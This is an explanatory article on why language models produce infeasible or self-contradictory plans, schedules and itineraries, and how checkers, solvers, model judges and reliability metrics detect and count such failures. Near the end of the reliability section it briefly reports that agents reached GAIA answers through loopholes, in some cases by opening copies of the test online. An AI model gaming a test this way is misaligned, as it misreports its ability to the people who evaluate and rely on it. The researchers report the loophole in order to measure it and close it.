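# Impossible and self-contradictory outputs from language models in planning and scheduling

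## What makes an output impossible or inconsistent

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large collection of examples. People ask such models for travel itineraries, staff rosters, project schedules and care plans, and the answers usually read well. But some describe things that cannot happen, such as a traveller keeping an appointment before any train could arrive, or a nurse working on two wards during the same hours. Others contain statements that could not all be true under any circumstances.

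### How a language model writes a plan

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers call these models autoregressive. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the formula behind them:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the text, and each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model planning a trip by using what it has learned about geography, transport and food. That knowledge can affect the itinerary only by making some tokens likelier than others. The formula has no term for a clock, a road or a cupboard. "Arrive at the clinic at 9:50" is likely enough to follow a pharmacy visit in an itinerary, whether or not someone could get there by then.

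A language model's computation can reach past the next word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet, the concept "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and the line ended in that word. The line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed the concept, and in "green", which didn't rhyme, when they inserted that concept instead. Many recent systems also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so they can work out an arrival time before including one in the plan.

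Fluency is poor evidence that a plan will work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) observed in *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* that a step can break the physical rules of a problem and still sound reasonable as English. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) say in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, that a command of language does not guarantee an understanding of how physical things behave.

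### An invented care plan

The following plan for one morning is invented. Suppose that a model has written it for a person with diabetes.

- 8:00: Put the insulin pen in the fridge.
- 9:00: Take the insulin pen from the travel bag.
- 9:30: The pharmacy visit ends. Drive to the clinic (35 minutes).
- 9:50: Appointment at the clinic.

There is only one pen, and nobody moves it between 8:00 and 9:00.

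Each line is plausible on its own, since people keep insulin in fridges and carry it in travel bags, and a 35-minute drive is ordinary. The faults appear only when a reader compares the lines. At 9:00 the pen is still in the fridge, so nobody can take it from the bag. A driver who leaves the pharmacy at 9:30 reaches the clinic at 10:05, which is 15 minutes after the appointment begins.

Comparing the lines two at a time is not enough, either. A visit that ends at 9:30, a 35-minute drive and an appointment at 9:50 are impossible together, though any two of them are compatible. Similarly, the pen could go into the fridge at 8:00 and come out of the bag at 9:00 if someone moved it in between, and it could come out of the bag without having been moved if it had been there from the start. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example,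 in which any two statements can be true together but not all three: A lies to the left of B, B lies to the left of C, and C lies between A and B.

### Constraints, states and contradictions

A constraint, or more strictly a hard constraint, is a condition that a plan must satisfy to be usable, such as a closing time or a limit on staff. Failing to meet a preference, which some researchers call a soft constraint, only makes the plan worse. The wording of a request often marks the difference. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), a collection of scheduling problems in plain language, uses "must" and "is required" for the hard constraints in one set of nurse rosters. For the preferences it uses phrases such as "should avoid", with a numerical penalty attached. A violation is one broken constraint in one plan.

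A plan is feasible if it satisfies every hard constraint at once, and a model's feasibility rate is the share of its plans that are feasible. The words "at once" carry most of the weight in this definition. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, a set of travel-planning tasks, require five things of a single itinerary:

- it meets the explicit request;
- every flight, hotel and attraction in it exists in the database;
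- each day's travel is physically possible in the time available;
- the total stays within budget;
- the arrangements suit needs that the traveller has not spelled out.

An itinerary that meets only four of the five constraints is not feasible by their standard. Which constraints are hard depends on who will use the plan. Step-free access, the last item, would be a preference for many travellers, but a traveller in a wheelchair cannot use a hotel without it.

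Under this definition, a plan can be almost entirely right and still be useless. The problems that Sharma and Sharma collected average about 30 constraints in one set of nurse rosters and 740 in one family of project schedules. Suppose that all of these were hard, and that a model satisfied each one independently with probability 0.99. A roster with 30 constraints would then be feasible with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, while a schedule with 740 would be feasible with probability 0.99⁷⁴⁰, or about 0.06%. Real violations are not independent, since one late task can delay everything that depends on it, so these figures don't predict how any actual model would perform.

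Wang and colleagues separate feasibility from optimality, which concerns whether a plan wastes steps, time or money. A carer who drives to the clinic by way of the next town and still arrives on time has followed a feasible but inefficient plan. Wang and colleagues do not count a plan as feasible if it fails to reach the goal, even when each step is possible on its own.

The state is everything true of the situation at a given moment, such as where each object is. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a test of cooking plans in a simulated kitchen, records each object's fixed properties, changeable condition and location. A chicken breast, for instance, can be cut and picked up, is raw and whole, and starts in the fridge. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. Picking up the chicken requires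 empty hands and leaves them holding the chicken. State tracking means keeping the state correct as each step changes it. In the care plan, the 8:00 step puts the pen in the fridge, but the 9:00 step requires it to be in the bag.

A contradiction is a set of statements that cannot all be true together. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) say that two sentences strictly contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. They consider this definition too narrow for practical use and prefer a looser one, which requires only that the sentences are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are contradictory under the looser definition, even though each might have sold the other a boat.

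The difference matters for plans because they leave so much out. Without the note that nobody moves the pen, the care plan would pass the strict test, since someone might have moved the pen without the plan recording it. A sensible reader would still object. De Marneffe and colleagues add that contradictory texts must concern the same event. The care plan is therefore contradictory only if it refers to the same pen throughout, and a second pen in the travel bag would remove the fault.

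### Four kinds of error

Impossible times occur when a plan leaves less time between two events than is needed, as with the drive to the clinic. This also happens when a task is scheduled to start before the task it depends on has finished. For example, a plan might have painters start on a room on Monday when the plaster will not be dry until Wednesday.

A plan exceeds capacity when it needs more people, machines, rooms or materials than are available. In the factory problems that Sharma and Sharma use, each operation needs a machine to itself for a fixed period, so overlapping two operations on one machine exceeds its capacity. Their project schedules have limits on shared resources, and a schedule can respect every duration and ordering but still break a limit because too many tasks run on the same day. One of their sets of nurse rosters requires an exact number of nurses for each shift,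 so both overstaffing and understaffing are capacity errors.

Assigning one nurse to two shifts at once is a staffing conflict rather than an impossible time, because the shift times are valid and a second nurse would solve the problem without changing them. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with separate counts for tasks in the wrong order, overlaps on a machine and excess use of a resource.

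A plan can also be impossible because of the state of an object, which more time or staff would not fix. The insulin pen is in the wrong place, and the plan has no step that moves it. In 2024, Wang and colleagues described two more cases, from a puzzle about a two-handed robot barman. The robot needs one empty hand to fill a glass, but GPT-4's plan had it fill a glass while holding a shaker in its left hand and the glass in its right. The rules also allow filling a glass only when it is empty, but the plan from o1-mini, an early reasoning model, poured a second ingredient into a glass that already held the first.

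A plan can mishandle the state of an object and still be possible. Lu and colleagues describe a cook who slices raw chicken on a board and then uses the same unwashed board for salad vegetables. Every step can be carried out, but the salad is served contaminated. They call this a latent failure, in contrast to an immediate one, such as trying to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge. The salad plan is infeasible only if food safety is a hard constraint, as it surely should be.

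The remaining kind consists of statements that contradict one another, as when a summary gives the number of appointments as three and the list below it has four. In a sense all the other kinds are contradictions too, because the lines of an infeasible plan and its constraints cannot all be true together. Contradictory statements still deserve a separate category because they can occur in an answer that nobody intends to carry out, such as an explanation or a family tree. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of errors in language models, defines this kind of inconsistency chiefly as two propositions that exclude each other. It also includes a proposition that conflicts with what a longer passage expresses, and cases like Lin and colleagues' three points need that wider definition.

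*PlanningBench* (2026) divides the errors differently, separating omitted constraints, wrong calculations or assignments, and failures of state tracking, which it describes as failures to preserve or update a developing solution. This scheme sorts errors by what went wrong while the plan was being made, whereas the four kinds above sort them by what is wrong with the result. The categories do not correspond one to one. The same finished plan, with a late arrival at the clinic, could result from a forgotten drive, an addition error, or a revision that lengthened the pharmacy visit but left the appointment time unchanged.

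### False facts

The best-known fault of language models is the false statement of fact, a common form of what researchers call hallucination. It differs from all four kinds of error above. If the care plan gave the wrong name for the doctor at the clinic, the mistake would conflict with nothing else in the plan, and the morning could go ahead. In an extreme example from Lin and colleagues, a model might describe a world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre. That description is absurd but could still be free of contradiction.

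Conversely, a plan can be impossible even when every fact in it is correct. If the pharmacy visit ends at 9:30 and the drive to the clinic takes 35 minutes, the patient cannot arrive for a 9:50 appointment. Checking each fact individually would not reveal this conflict, which is why Qi and colleagues test separately whether the places in an itinerary exist and whether a traveller could get from one to the next in time.

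A false fact and a self-contradiction can occur in the same answer. Li and colleagues discuss an answer about Joe Biden's record as president that gives the wrong year for the start of his presidency and then lists something he supposedly did during Donald Trump's term. The year is a false fact. The item from Trump's term contradicts the answer's own description of the list as things Biden did as president, and would do so even if the year were right.

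### Faults in the text and faults in the world

Readers can detect some impossibilities from the text alone but need outside knowledge to detect others. De Marneffe and colleagues found a similar division among contradictions in news reports and other writing. They class contradictions based on negations, opposites and mismatched numbers or dates as comparatively easy for a program to find, often without fully understanding the sentences. Other contradictions require knowledge of the world. In one report, police defused rockets at a plant where about 100 people were working, and in another, 100 people were injured. To recognize the conflict, a reader must know that a defused rocket does not explode.

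The care plan gives the driving time, so a reader can find the late arrival from the plan alone. The reader must add 35 minutes to 9:30 to see the conflict with 9:50, so the fault is not a plain mismatch of numbers. If the plan left out the driving time, it would be just as impossible, but a reader would need a map or some experience of the road to notice.

Suppose instead that the model had written "15 minutes". The lines would then agree, with five minutes to spare, but the patient would still arrive at 10:05. The false driving time makes an impossible schedule look possible. To catch the error, a program would have to look up the driving time rather than only compare the lines of the plan.

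## How impossible outputs are detected and counted

Researchers automate plan checking in several ways. Some write fixed rules, some simulate the plan's steps, and some use a solver, a program that searches for a plan satisfying every constraint. These are all checkers, programs that test a plan without relying on the model that wrote it. A second language model can also judge the plan. Each method misses errors that another would catch, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows which method the researchers used.

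### Fixed rules

A rule might require each visit to start no earlier than the end of the previous visit plus the travel time. To check the care plan against this rule, a program adds the 35 minutes of travel to the 9:30 finish and compares the result, 10:05, with the next visit's 9:50 start. The check gives the same result every time, and the program can identify the line that breaks the rule.

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests travel planning over several turns of conversation and applies similar rules to itineraries timed to the minute. Its program checks that the hotels, restaurants and trains exist, that the times are in order, that venues are open, that the data support each transfer and that the costs add up. It takes its facts from a fixed collection of data on 40 Chinese cities, including 7.2 million local transport records.

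Constraints change during a conversation, so the program keeps a list of the hard constraints in force, adds each new one and deletes any that the traveller cancels. If a traveller asks for a hotel with a lift and two turns later asks for a cheaper hotel, the lift is still a hard constraint.

Rule-based checks catch only the errors their rules cover. Rules about travel times and opening hours would pass the 9:00 step with the insulin pen, because none of them concerns where objects are. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own rules may not cover everything. Rule-based checks also need a plan that a program can read. If the plan is in ordinary prose, someone has to extract the times first, and an extraction mistake looks the same as a mistake in the plan.

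A checker can also be wrong. τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk, and a program compares the final state of a database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a web page about the test's airline tasks, explains why researchers there use only 26 of the original 50. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required cancellations that the airline's policy forbade, so anyone who followed the policy would have failed. Some tasks referred to dates that had already passed, which made the requested actions impossible.

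### Carrying out the steps in order

Another kind of checker keeps a record of the state and works through the plan one step at a time. If a step's preconditions hold, the checker applies the step's effects to the record and moves on. If they do not, the step is impossible. Lu and colleagues' simulated kitchen works this way.

For the insulin pen, the program needs to record only the pen's location, which it changes only when a step moves the pen. The 8:00 step sets the location to "fridge". The 9:00 step requires the pen to be in the travel bag. No step moves the pen in between, so the recorded location is still "fridge" and the 9:00 step fails.

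The record has a single entry for each object, so it can never place the pen in the fridge and the bag at once. An entry changes only when a step changes it, so this procedure assumes that anything the plan leaves out did not happen. The strict definition of contradiction, by contrast, allows for unrecorded moves. The procedure therefore raises some false alarms, since people often leave obvious steps out of plans. A designer has to decide which omissions to allow, and has to give two pens separate entries if there are two.

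Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, used VAL, an established program, to run language models' plans for formal puzzles. On average, only the first 2.65 actions of a model's plan could be executed, while plans from a conventional planning program averaged 8.4 actions. Of the models' plans, 21.9% reached the goal. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

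The simulation stopped at the first impossible action, which can make a plan look worse than it is. In one puzzle, block b sat on block c, and the aim was a tower with a on c and c on b. Qwen-Coder's plan began by lifting a off c. Since a was not on c, the plan failed at once, with no executable actions, and a pass-or-fail score would not distinguish it from a meaningless plan. But when Armony and colleagues swapped the names a and b throughout the plan, it contained all six actions of the shortest solution in the right order, plus two unnecessary ones.

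A simulation also checks only the properties that its designers included. If it has no entry for the cleanliness of a chopping board, the contaminated salad from the first section passes. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) checked their descriptions of seven families of puzzles by independently rebuilding the lists of possible actions and running 1,006 known solutions through them. None failed, which is good evidence that the rebuilt lists don't forbid anything they should allow. It is weaker evidence that they forbid everything they should, because a correct solution would still pass if a precondition were missing.

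### A test for impossible times

The simulation can show that one timetable fails, but not whether a different timetable would work. For many constraints on times, an exact test exists. It starts by writing each constraint in the form

t_j − t_i ≤ w_ij

where t_i and t_j are the times of two events, in minutes, and w_ij is the longest that event j may come after event i. A minimum gap fits the same form with the events reversed. If j must come at least 35 minutes after i, then t_i − t_j ≤ −35.

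In the care plan, let P be the end of the pharmacy visit and C the start of the appointment. The plan puts the appointment 20 minutes after the visit, and the drive takes 35 minutes:

- t_C − t_P ≤ 20
- t_P − t_C ≤ −35

Adding the two constraints cancels t_P and t_C and leaves 0 ≤ 20 − 35, or 0 ≤ −15. This is false, so no values of t_P and t_C satisfy both constraints.

The general version uses a diagram with a point for each event and an arrow from i to j, labelled w_ij, for each constraint. The care plan's two constraints form a cycle, from P to C and back to P, whose labels sum to −15. When the constraints around any cycle are added, each event's time appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left-hand sides sum to zero. If the labels sum to a negative number, the constraints therefore cannot all hold.

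Clock times need one extra point, O, for a fixed moment, here 8:00. The visit ends no earlier than 9:30, so t_O − t_P ≤ −90. The appointment starts no later than 9:50, so t_C − t_O ≤ 110. With the 35-minute drive included, the cycle from O to C to P and back to O again sums to 110 − 35 − 90 = −15. No two of these three arrows form a cycle, so comparing the constraints in pairs would not reveal the contradiction.

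Conversely, if no cycle has a negative sum, a workable timetable exists. We can find one by adding a starting point with an arrow labelled 0 to every event, then setting each event's time to the length of the shortest route to it from that point. The shortest route to j cannot be longer than the shortest route to i followed by the arrow from i to j, so t_j ≤ t_i + w_ij, which is the original constraint. If there were a negative cycle, some events would have no shortest route, because going round the cycle again would always make the route shorter. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard procedure, finds either the shortest routes or a negative cycle, and its work grows roughly with the number of events multiplied by the number of constraints.

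A negative cycle also helps with the repair because it identifies constraints that conflict, and its sum gives the shortfall, here 15 minutes. Moving the appointment to 10:05 raises the label of 20 to 35 and the sum to zero, so the patient arrives exactly on time. But the test doesn't check whether its labels are correct. With the false driving time of 15 minutes from the first section, the sum is 20 − 15 = 5, so the impossible morning schedule passes the test.

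### Solvers

Constraints on staff and machines often involve a choice that the form above cannot express. If one nurse must make two home visits, either visit can come first, but they cannot overlap. Each order gives its own set of time constraints, and a program could test both. Ten jobs on one machine have 3,628,800 possible orders. A good solver can rule out large groups of orders at once instead of trying each one.

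A solver can also show whether the request was possible. Suppose the solver can add steps to the care plan but can't change any times. It would quickly fix the pen error by adding a step at 8:30 in which someone moves the pen from the fridge to the bag. For the drive, it would prove that no repair exists. The model therefore failed to produce a workable plan for the pen when one existed, but for the drive it should have told the user that the times conflict.

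Debnath and colleagues ran a simple solver with a fixed search budget on their 200 block-stacking problems, and it solved 126. They left the other 74 unlabeled because running out of budget does not show that a problem is unsolvable. Anyone who counted those problems as impossible would wrongly credit a model for declining to solve them.

Someone must also translate the request into constraints before a solver can start. If the translation leaves out the driving time, even an exact solver will accept a morning schedule that nobody could follow.

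### Language models as judges

Some faults are hard to write rules for. A day of sightseeing can satisfy every timetable and still exhaust an elderly traveller. Chen and colleagues therefore have language models play the traveller and score each activity from 1 to 5 on factors such as tiredness and time pressure. They use four judges, from the Qwen, Claude, Gemini and GPT families, and take the median score.

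The judges' scores differ greatly from the rules' scores. Plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from February 2026, scored 0.88 for feasibility and 0.90 for hard constraints but only 0.51 for the simulated traveller's experience. The error analysis recorded fatigue in 97% of its plans. Nearly all the plans may be tiring, or the judges may be too quick to report fatigue. Either way, a complaint about almost every plan does little to help choose between them. Chen and colleagues had people review the judges' reasons in 50 cases, covering 1,825 activities, but accept that a language model cannot replace a traveller's physical experience.

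Model judges also have known biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes how judges can favour an answer because of its position in a pair, because it is longer, or because they wrote it themselves. An itinerary that justifies every stop at length might therefore score well without being more feasible. Showing a pair of plans in both orders exposes the effect of position. Taking the median score of judges from different companies limits the influence of any one judge's preferences, but not of a preference they all share.

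Even an unbiased model judge can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the plan. A rule should check whether 9:30 plus 35 minutes is later than 9:50, because using a judge only adds a chance of error. The choice is less clear when the evidence is a long conversation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to read customer-service records and mark violations such as an incorrect refund. Their instructions had to specify what was not a violation, such as showing customers data they had asked to see. They list the use of a model judge as a limitation. Researchers could test a judge for planning by giving it plans with known faults, such as the late drive, along with corrected copies, and counting how often it tells them apart.

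### Three measures of failure

Once a checker has found the violations, there is more than one way to summarize them. Suppose that a model writes N plans, and that plan i has m_i hard constraints, of which it breaks v_i. Three common measures are:

- feasibility rate = (number of plans with v_i = 0) / N
- violations per plan = (v₁ + … + v_N) / N
- average share of constraints met = the average of 1 − v_i / m_i over the N plans

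The average share of constraints met, the average number of violations per plan, and the feasibility rate (the share of plans that meet every constraint) can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose each plan has 40 constraints and the model meets each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. On average, it meets 98% of the constraints and has 0.8 violations per plan, but its feasibility rate is only 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

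As with the project schedules in the first section, assuming independence is unrealistic. A model that breaks a rule about night shifts once may break it every night. Similarly, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) notes that when a system has several AI components, those that use the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong answer.

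The 45% figure assumes that violations are independent, and the actual feasibility rate can be much higher or lower. In 100 such plans there are 4,000 constraints and, on average, 80 violations. The feasibility rate is 20% if each violation falls in a different plan and 98% if all 80 fall in two plans, although the average share of constraints met is 98% in both cases. When one mistake causes many violations, the feasibility rate tends to be higher than the independent calculation suggests. It can also be lower, for example if the model usually meets either the budget or the requirement for a step-free hotel by breaking the other.

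In Chen and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.90 on hard constraints, which is higher than the share of its plans that met every hard constraint. That share was at most 76%, because 24% of the plans had an error in a transport requirement.

Violation counts also depend on the checker. A simulation that stops at the first impossible step reports at most one violation per plan, while a program that checks every appointment separately may report four for a single late departure. When plans differ in size, the score also depends on whether it is averaged across plans or calculated from all constraints together. If a model breaks two of the four constraints in a short plan and none of the 40 in a long one, the average share met per plan is 75%, but the share met across all 44 constraints is 95%.

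Feasibility scores also depend on which outputs count as plans. Chen and colleagues calculate feasibility only where a plan was the right response and the model provided one, rather than asking a question or reporting that no solution existed. Qwen3.5-122B chose the right kind of response on just 34% of turns, but its plans scored 0.69 for feasibility. GPT-5.4 Mini scored slightly lower on feasibility, at 0.65, but chose the right kind of response on 78% of turns, so it would serve most users better. Pan and colleagues argue that a system behaves reliably when it recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the question to a person. On that view, a model should sometimes get credit for declining to write a plan.

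### Repeated runs

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so one success does not guarantee another. The measure pass^k, which researchers use with τ-bench, is the chance that all of k runs succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k

A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8, the chance that all eight runs succeed, of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a model with success rate p. For a model that succeeds half the time, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. Pass@k suits someone who has a good checker and can discard the failures, while pass^k suits someone who has to use whatever the model produces.

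When tasks vary in difficulty, pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks, where p is the model's chance of success on each task. This can differ greatly from the overall success rate raised to the power k. If a model always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its success rate and its pass^8 are both 90%, while 0.9^8 is about 43%. To estimate pass^k for one task from repeated runs, researchers take the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

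*Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5 scores, the share of tasks a model completes in all five runs, from a test of 18 models on office tasks that Toloka, an AI data company, ran itself. GPT-5.5 came first with 52%. If every task had been equally hard, this would imply a success rate of about 88% on a single run, since the fifth root of 0.52 is about 0.88. But Toloka reports that GPT-5.5 reached only about 60% even under the company's most generous scoring, so the failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks. Whether a model's errors are random or systematic affects what can be done about them.

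### The reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues give a fuller account of repeated performance in agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, for example to search for flights and change bookings. They draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve formulas.

A February 2026 draft covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks are the 26 airline requests from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a test that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in choosing tokens, to zero where a model allowed it. They warn that this may make agents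 look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy.

**Consistency** compares the five attempts at each task. Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, averaged over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Two other measures, one for the mix of actions and one for their order, are 1 minus the average difference between pairs of attempts. A fourth, for the use of resources such as time and money, is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources.

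**Robustness** is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers altered conditions by making tools fail, rewording requests and changing data formats, for instance from "14:00" to "2:00 PM".

Predictability concerns the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that an agent reports after each task. The main formula is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For a failed task with 95% confidence, (c − y)² is about 0.90. Calibration, a separate measure, groups tasks by confidence and takes 1 minus the average gap between each group's confidence and its success rate, weighted by group size. Discrimination, another measure, is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence.

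**Safety** is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with violations by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. The most serious violations have a severity of 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the average of the other three dimensions, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online record of results, shows that accuracy across both sets of tasks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The tracker's page *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that this 2024 model had an outcome consistency of 0.761 with an accuracy of only 20.5%, because it failed many tasks every time. The pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover newer models.

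| Model and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.380 | 0.979 | 0.551 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.695 | 0.922 | 0.968 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.844 | 0.973 | 0.962 | 0.89 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points but outcome consistency by only 0.034. Predictability improved more. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across all 15 models, calibration and safety improved noticeably over time, while consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but some did much worse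 when the researchers reworded the request.

The final version also corrects the formula for outcome consistency. *New Paper*, the February summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave scores between 30% and 75%. The original formula overestimated the variation between attempts, so any task without five identical outcomes scored zero, even one with four successes. The February scores were in effect the share of tasks on which all five attempts agreed. With the corrected formula and newer models, the scores range from 55% to 87%. The team also found and closed gaps that let agents reach the GAIA answers, in some cases by opening copies of the test online. A check of only the final answer would have counted those attempts as successes.

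Neither test is specifically about scheduling, so these scores do not measure how often an agent would produce an infeasible roster. Measuring reliability separately from accuracy would be unnecessary for an agent that always succeeded, since it would be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this reasonable objection but think that high-stakes work without supervision would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the distinction stopped mattering. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. A ward manager can check just the night shifts if an agent's mistakes always involve them, but someone has to check the whole roster every week if the mistakes turn up in different places each time.

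## Itineraries that cannot be followed

Travel planning is a popular test for language models because a single trip combines many kinds of constraint, such as distances, opening hours, bookings and a budget. A program can check all of these against a database.

### Common faults

An itinerary might end a museum visit at 14:00 and start a boat tour at 14:15 on the far side of the city. This is the same fault as the late drive in the care plan, and the negative-cycle test would find it given the true travel time. A visit must both start and end within opening hours, so a two-hour museum visit can't start at 16:00 if the museum closes at 17:00. Bookings can also overlap, as when dinner lasts from 19:00 to 21:00 and a concert begins at 20:00.

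An impossible order of cities is harder to spot. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) includes a problem in which a traveller has 18 days for six cities and takes only direct flights:

- Tallinn for 4 days, with a workshop between days 1 and 4;
- Bucharest for 5 days, with a show from day 6 to day 10;
- Dublin for 5 days, with a conference from day 10 to day 14;
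- Split for 5 days;
- Prague for 2 days;
- Budapest for 2 days.

The stays add up to 23 days, but the trip takes only 18 because each of the five flight days counts towards two cities. Tallinn must come first, Bucharest and Dublin take up days 6 to 14, and Split fits only at the end. Prague and Budapest go between Tallinn and Bucharest, with Prague before Budapest because there is no direct flight from Tallinn to Budapest. An itinerary that swaps Prague and Budapest still gives every city the right number of days, but it requires a direct flight that does not exist.

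Totals go wrong when a plan leaves out part of a calculation. In *TREK*, the travel test from the first section, a hotel's price covers one night in a room for two people. Five people staying three nights need three rooms, and at $120 each per night, the total is $1,080. A plan that multiplies only by the number of nights gives $360, so a trip that is over budget appears affordable.

### Reported mishaps

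Travel Weekly's *The limits of artificial intelligence in travel planning* describes a ski trip to Japan that ChatGPT planned for Jay Stevens, the chief executive of a British tour operator. Stevens took a train from Tokyo to rural Yamagata and walked to a bus station for the last leg to his hotel. ChatGPT had got the bus timetable wrong, and at 11:11pm he was standing in the snow with no bus. He eventually hailed a taxi.

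On another night Stevens visited a hot spring that ChatGPT had recommended. The plan did not allow for how few taxis run late in the area, and Stevens was 20 minutes into a two-hour walk when a stranger offered a lift. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Travel Weekly that users should check transport timetables with official sources.

Like the false driving time in the care plan, the bus error would not have shown up in a comparison of the itinerary's lines.

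Other errors are obvious on a map. Afar's *If You’re Using AI to Plan Your Travel* describes a traveller who wanted to take a campervan from North Carolina to Minnesota, driving less than six hours a day. ChatGPT's route went straight across Lake Michigan. Google's Gemini, which can use Google Maps, found a way around the lake but made one day's drive too long. Anecdotes like this don't show how common such errors are.

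### The 2024 tests and their latest scores

Two tests from 2024, TravelPlanner and NATURAL PLAN, gave the first widely quoted failure rates. In TravelPlanner, an agent searches six travel databases and writes a plan for a trip of several days. The main score, the final pass rate, is the share of plans that are feasible, and an agent using GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.6%.

*CRAFT* (November 2026), a paper on route planning, still quotes that figure as evidence that language models plan unreliably. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (November 2026) compares its system with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Neither the figure nor the comparison measures how well current models plan. However, *TravelEval* (2026) found only marginal gains from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on some of its measures of travel plans, so newer models aren't always much better.

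*CRAFT* also points out that the TravelPlanner test supplies travel times in a table, so a system can get a perfect score without working out a route.

NATURAL PLAN puts all the necessary information in the prompt. Its 3,600 problems cover trips like the six-city one above, meetings with friends around a city, and calendar appointments. In 2024 every model scored below 5% on trips with ten cities. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report much higher scores for two newer models:

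| Model | Trips | Meetings | Calendars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% | 84.4% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.3% | 85.3% | 82.9% |

La Malfa and colleagues describe the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates strong models. GPT-5.4's score on trips is too low to fit that description, but it is doubtful evidence of poor planning. When GPT-5.4 only translated each trip into formal constraints and a conventional planning program did the search, the score was 3.3%. The low scores therefore probably came from how GPT-5.4 understood the problems, or from the grading, rather than from the search for a route. For instance, GPT-5.4 could have missed the convention that a flight day counts twice. The grader was another language model, GPT-5-mini, which compared each plan with a reference answer, and the paper warns that this kind of grading is brittle. The scores also come from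 only three runs of 50 problems each.

### TREK

Qi and colleagues used a rule-based checker instead of model judges. They generated an artificial world of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities, with mutually consistent prices, routes and locations, so the checker can decide whether any plan works. Of their 800 requests, 533 are solvable and 267 are not. Each solvable request has a reference itinerary that passes every check, which proves that a perfect score is possible. Fifteen reviewers, five of them from the travel industry, rated these itineraries an average of 4.25 out of 5 for realism and for whether a traveller could follow them.

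The checker covers nine dimensions:

- the plan contains everything the request names and accounts for every day;
- every flight, hotel, attraction and car exists in the database;
- the bookings suit the type of traveller;
- a trip to one city includes that city;
- a trip to several cities includes all of them;
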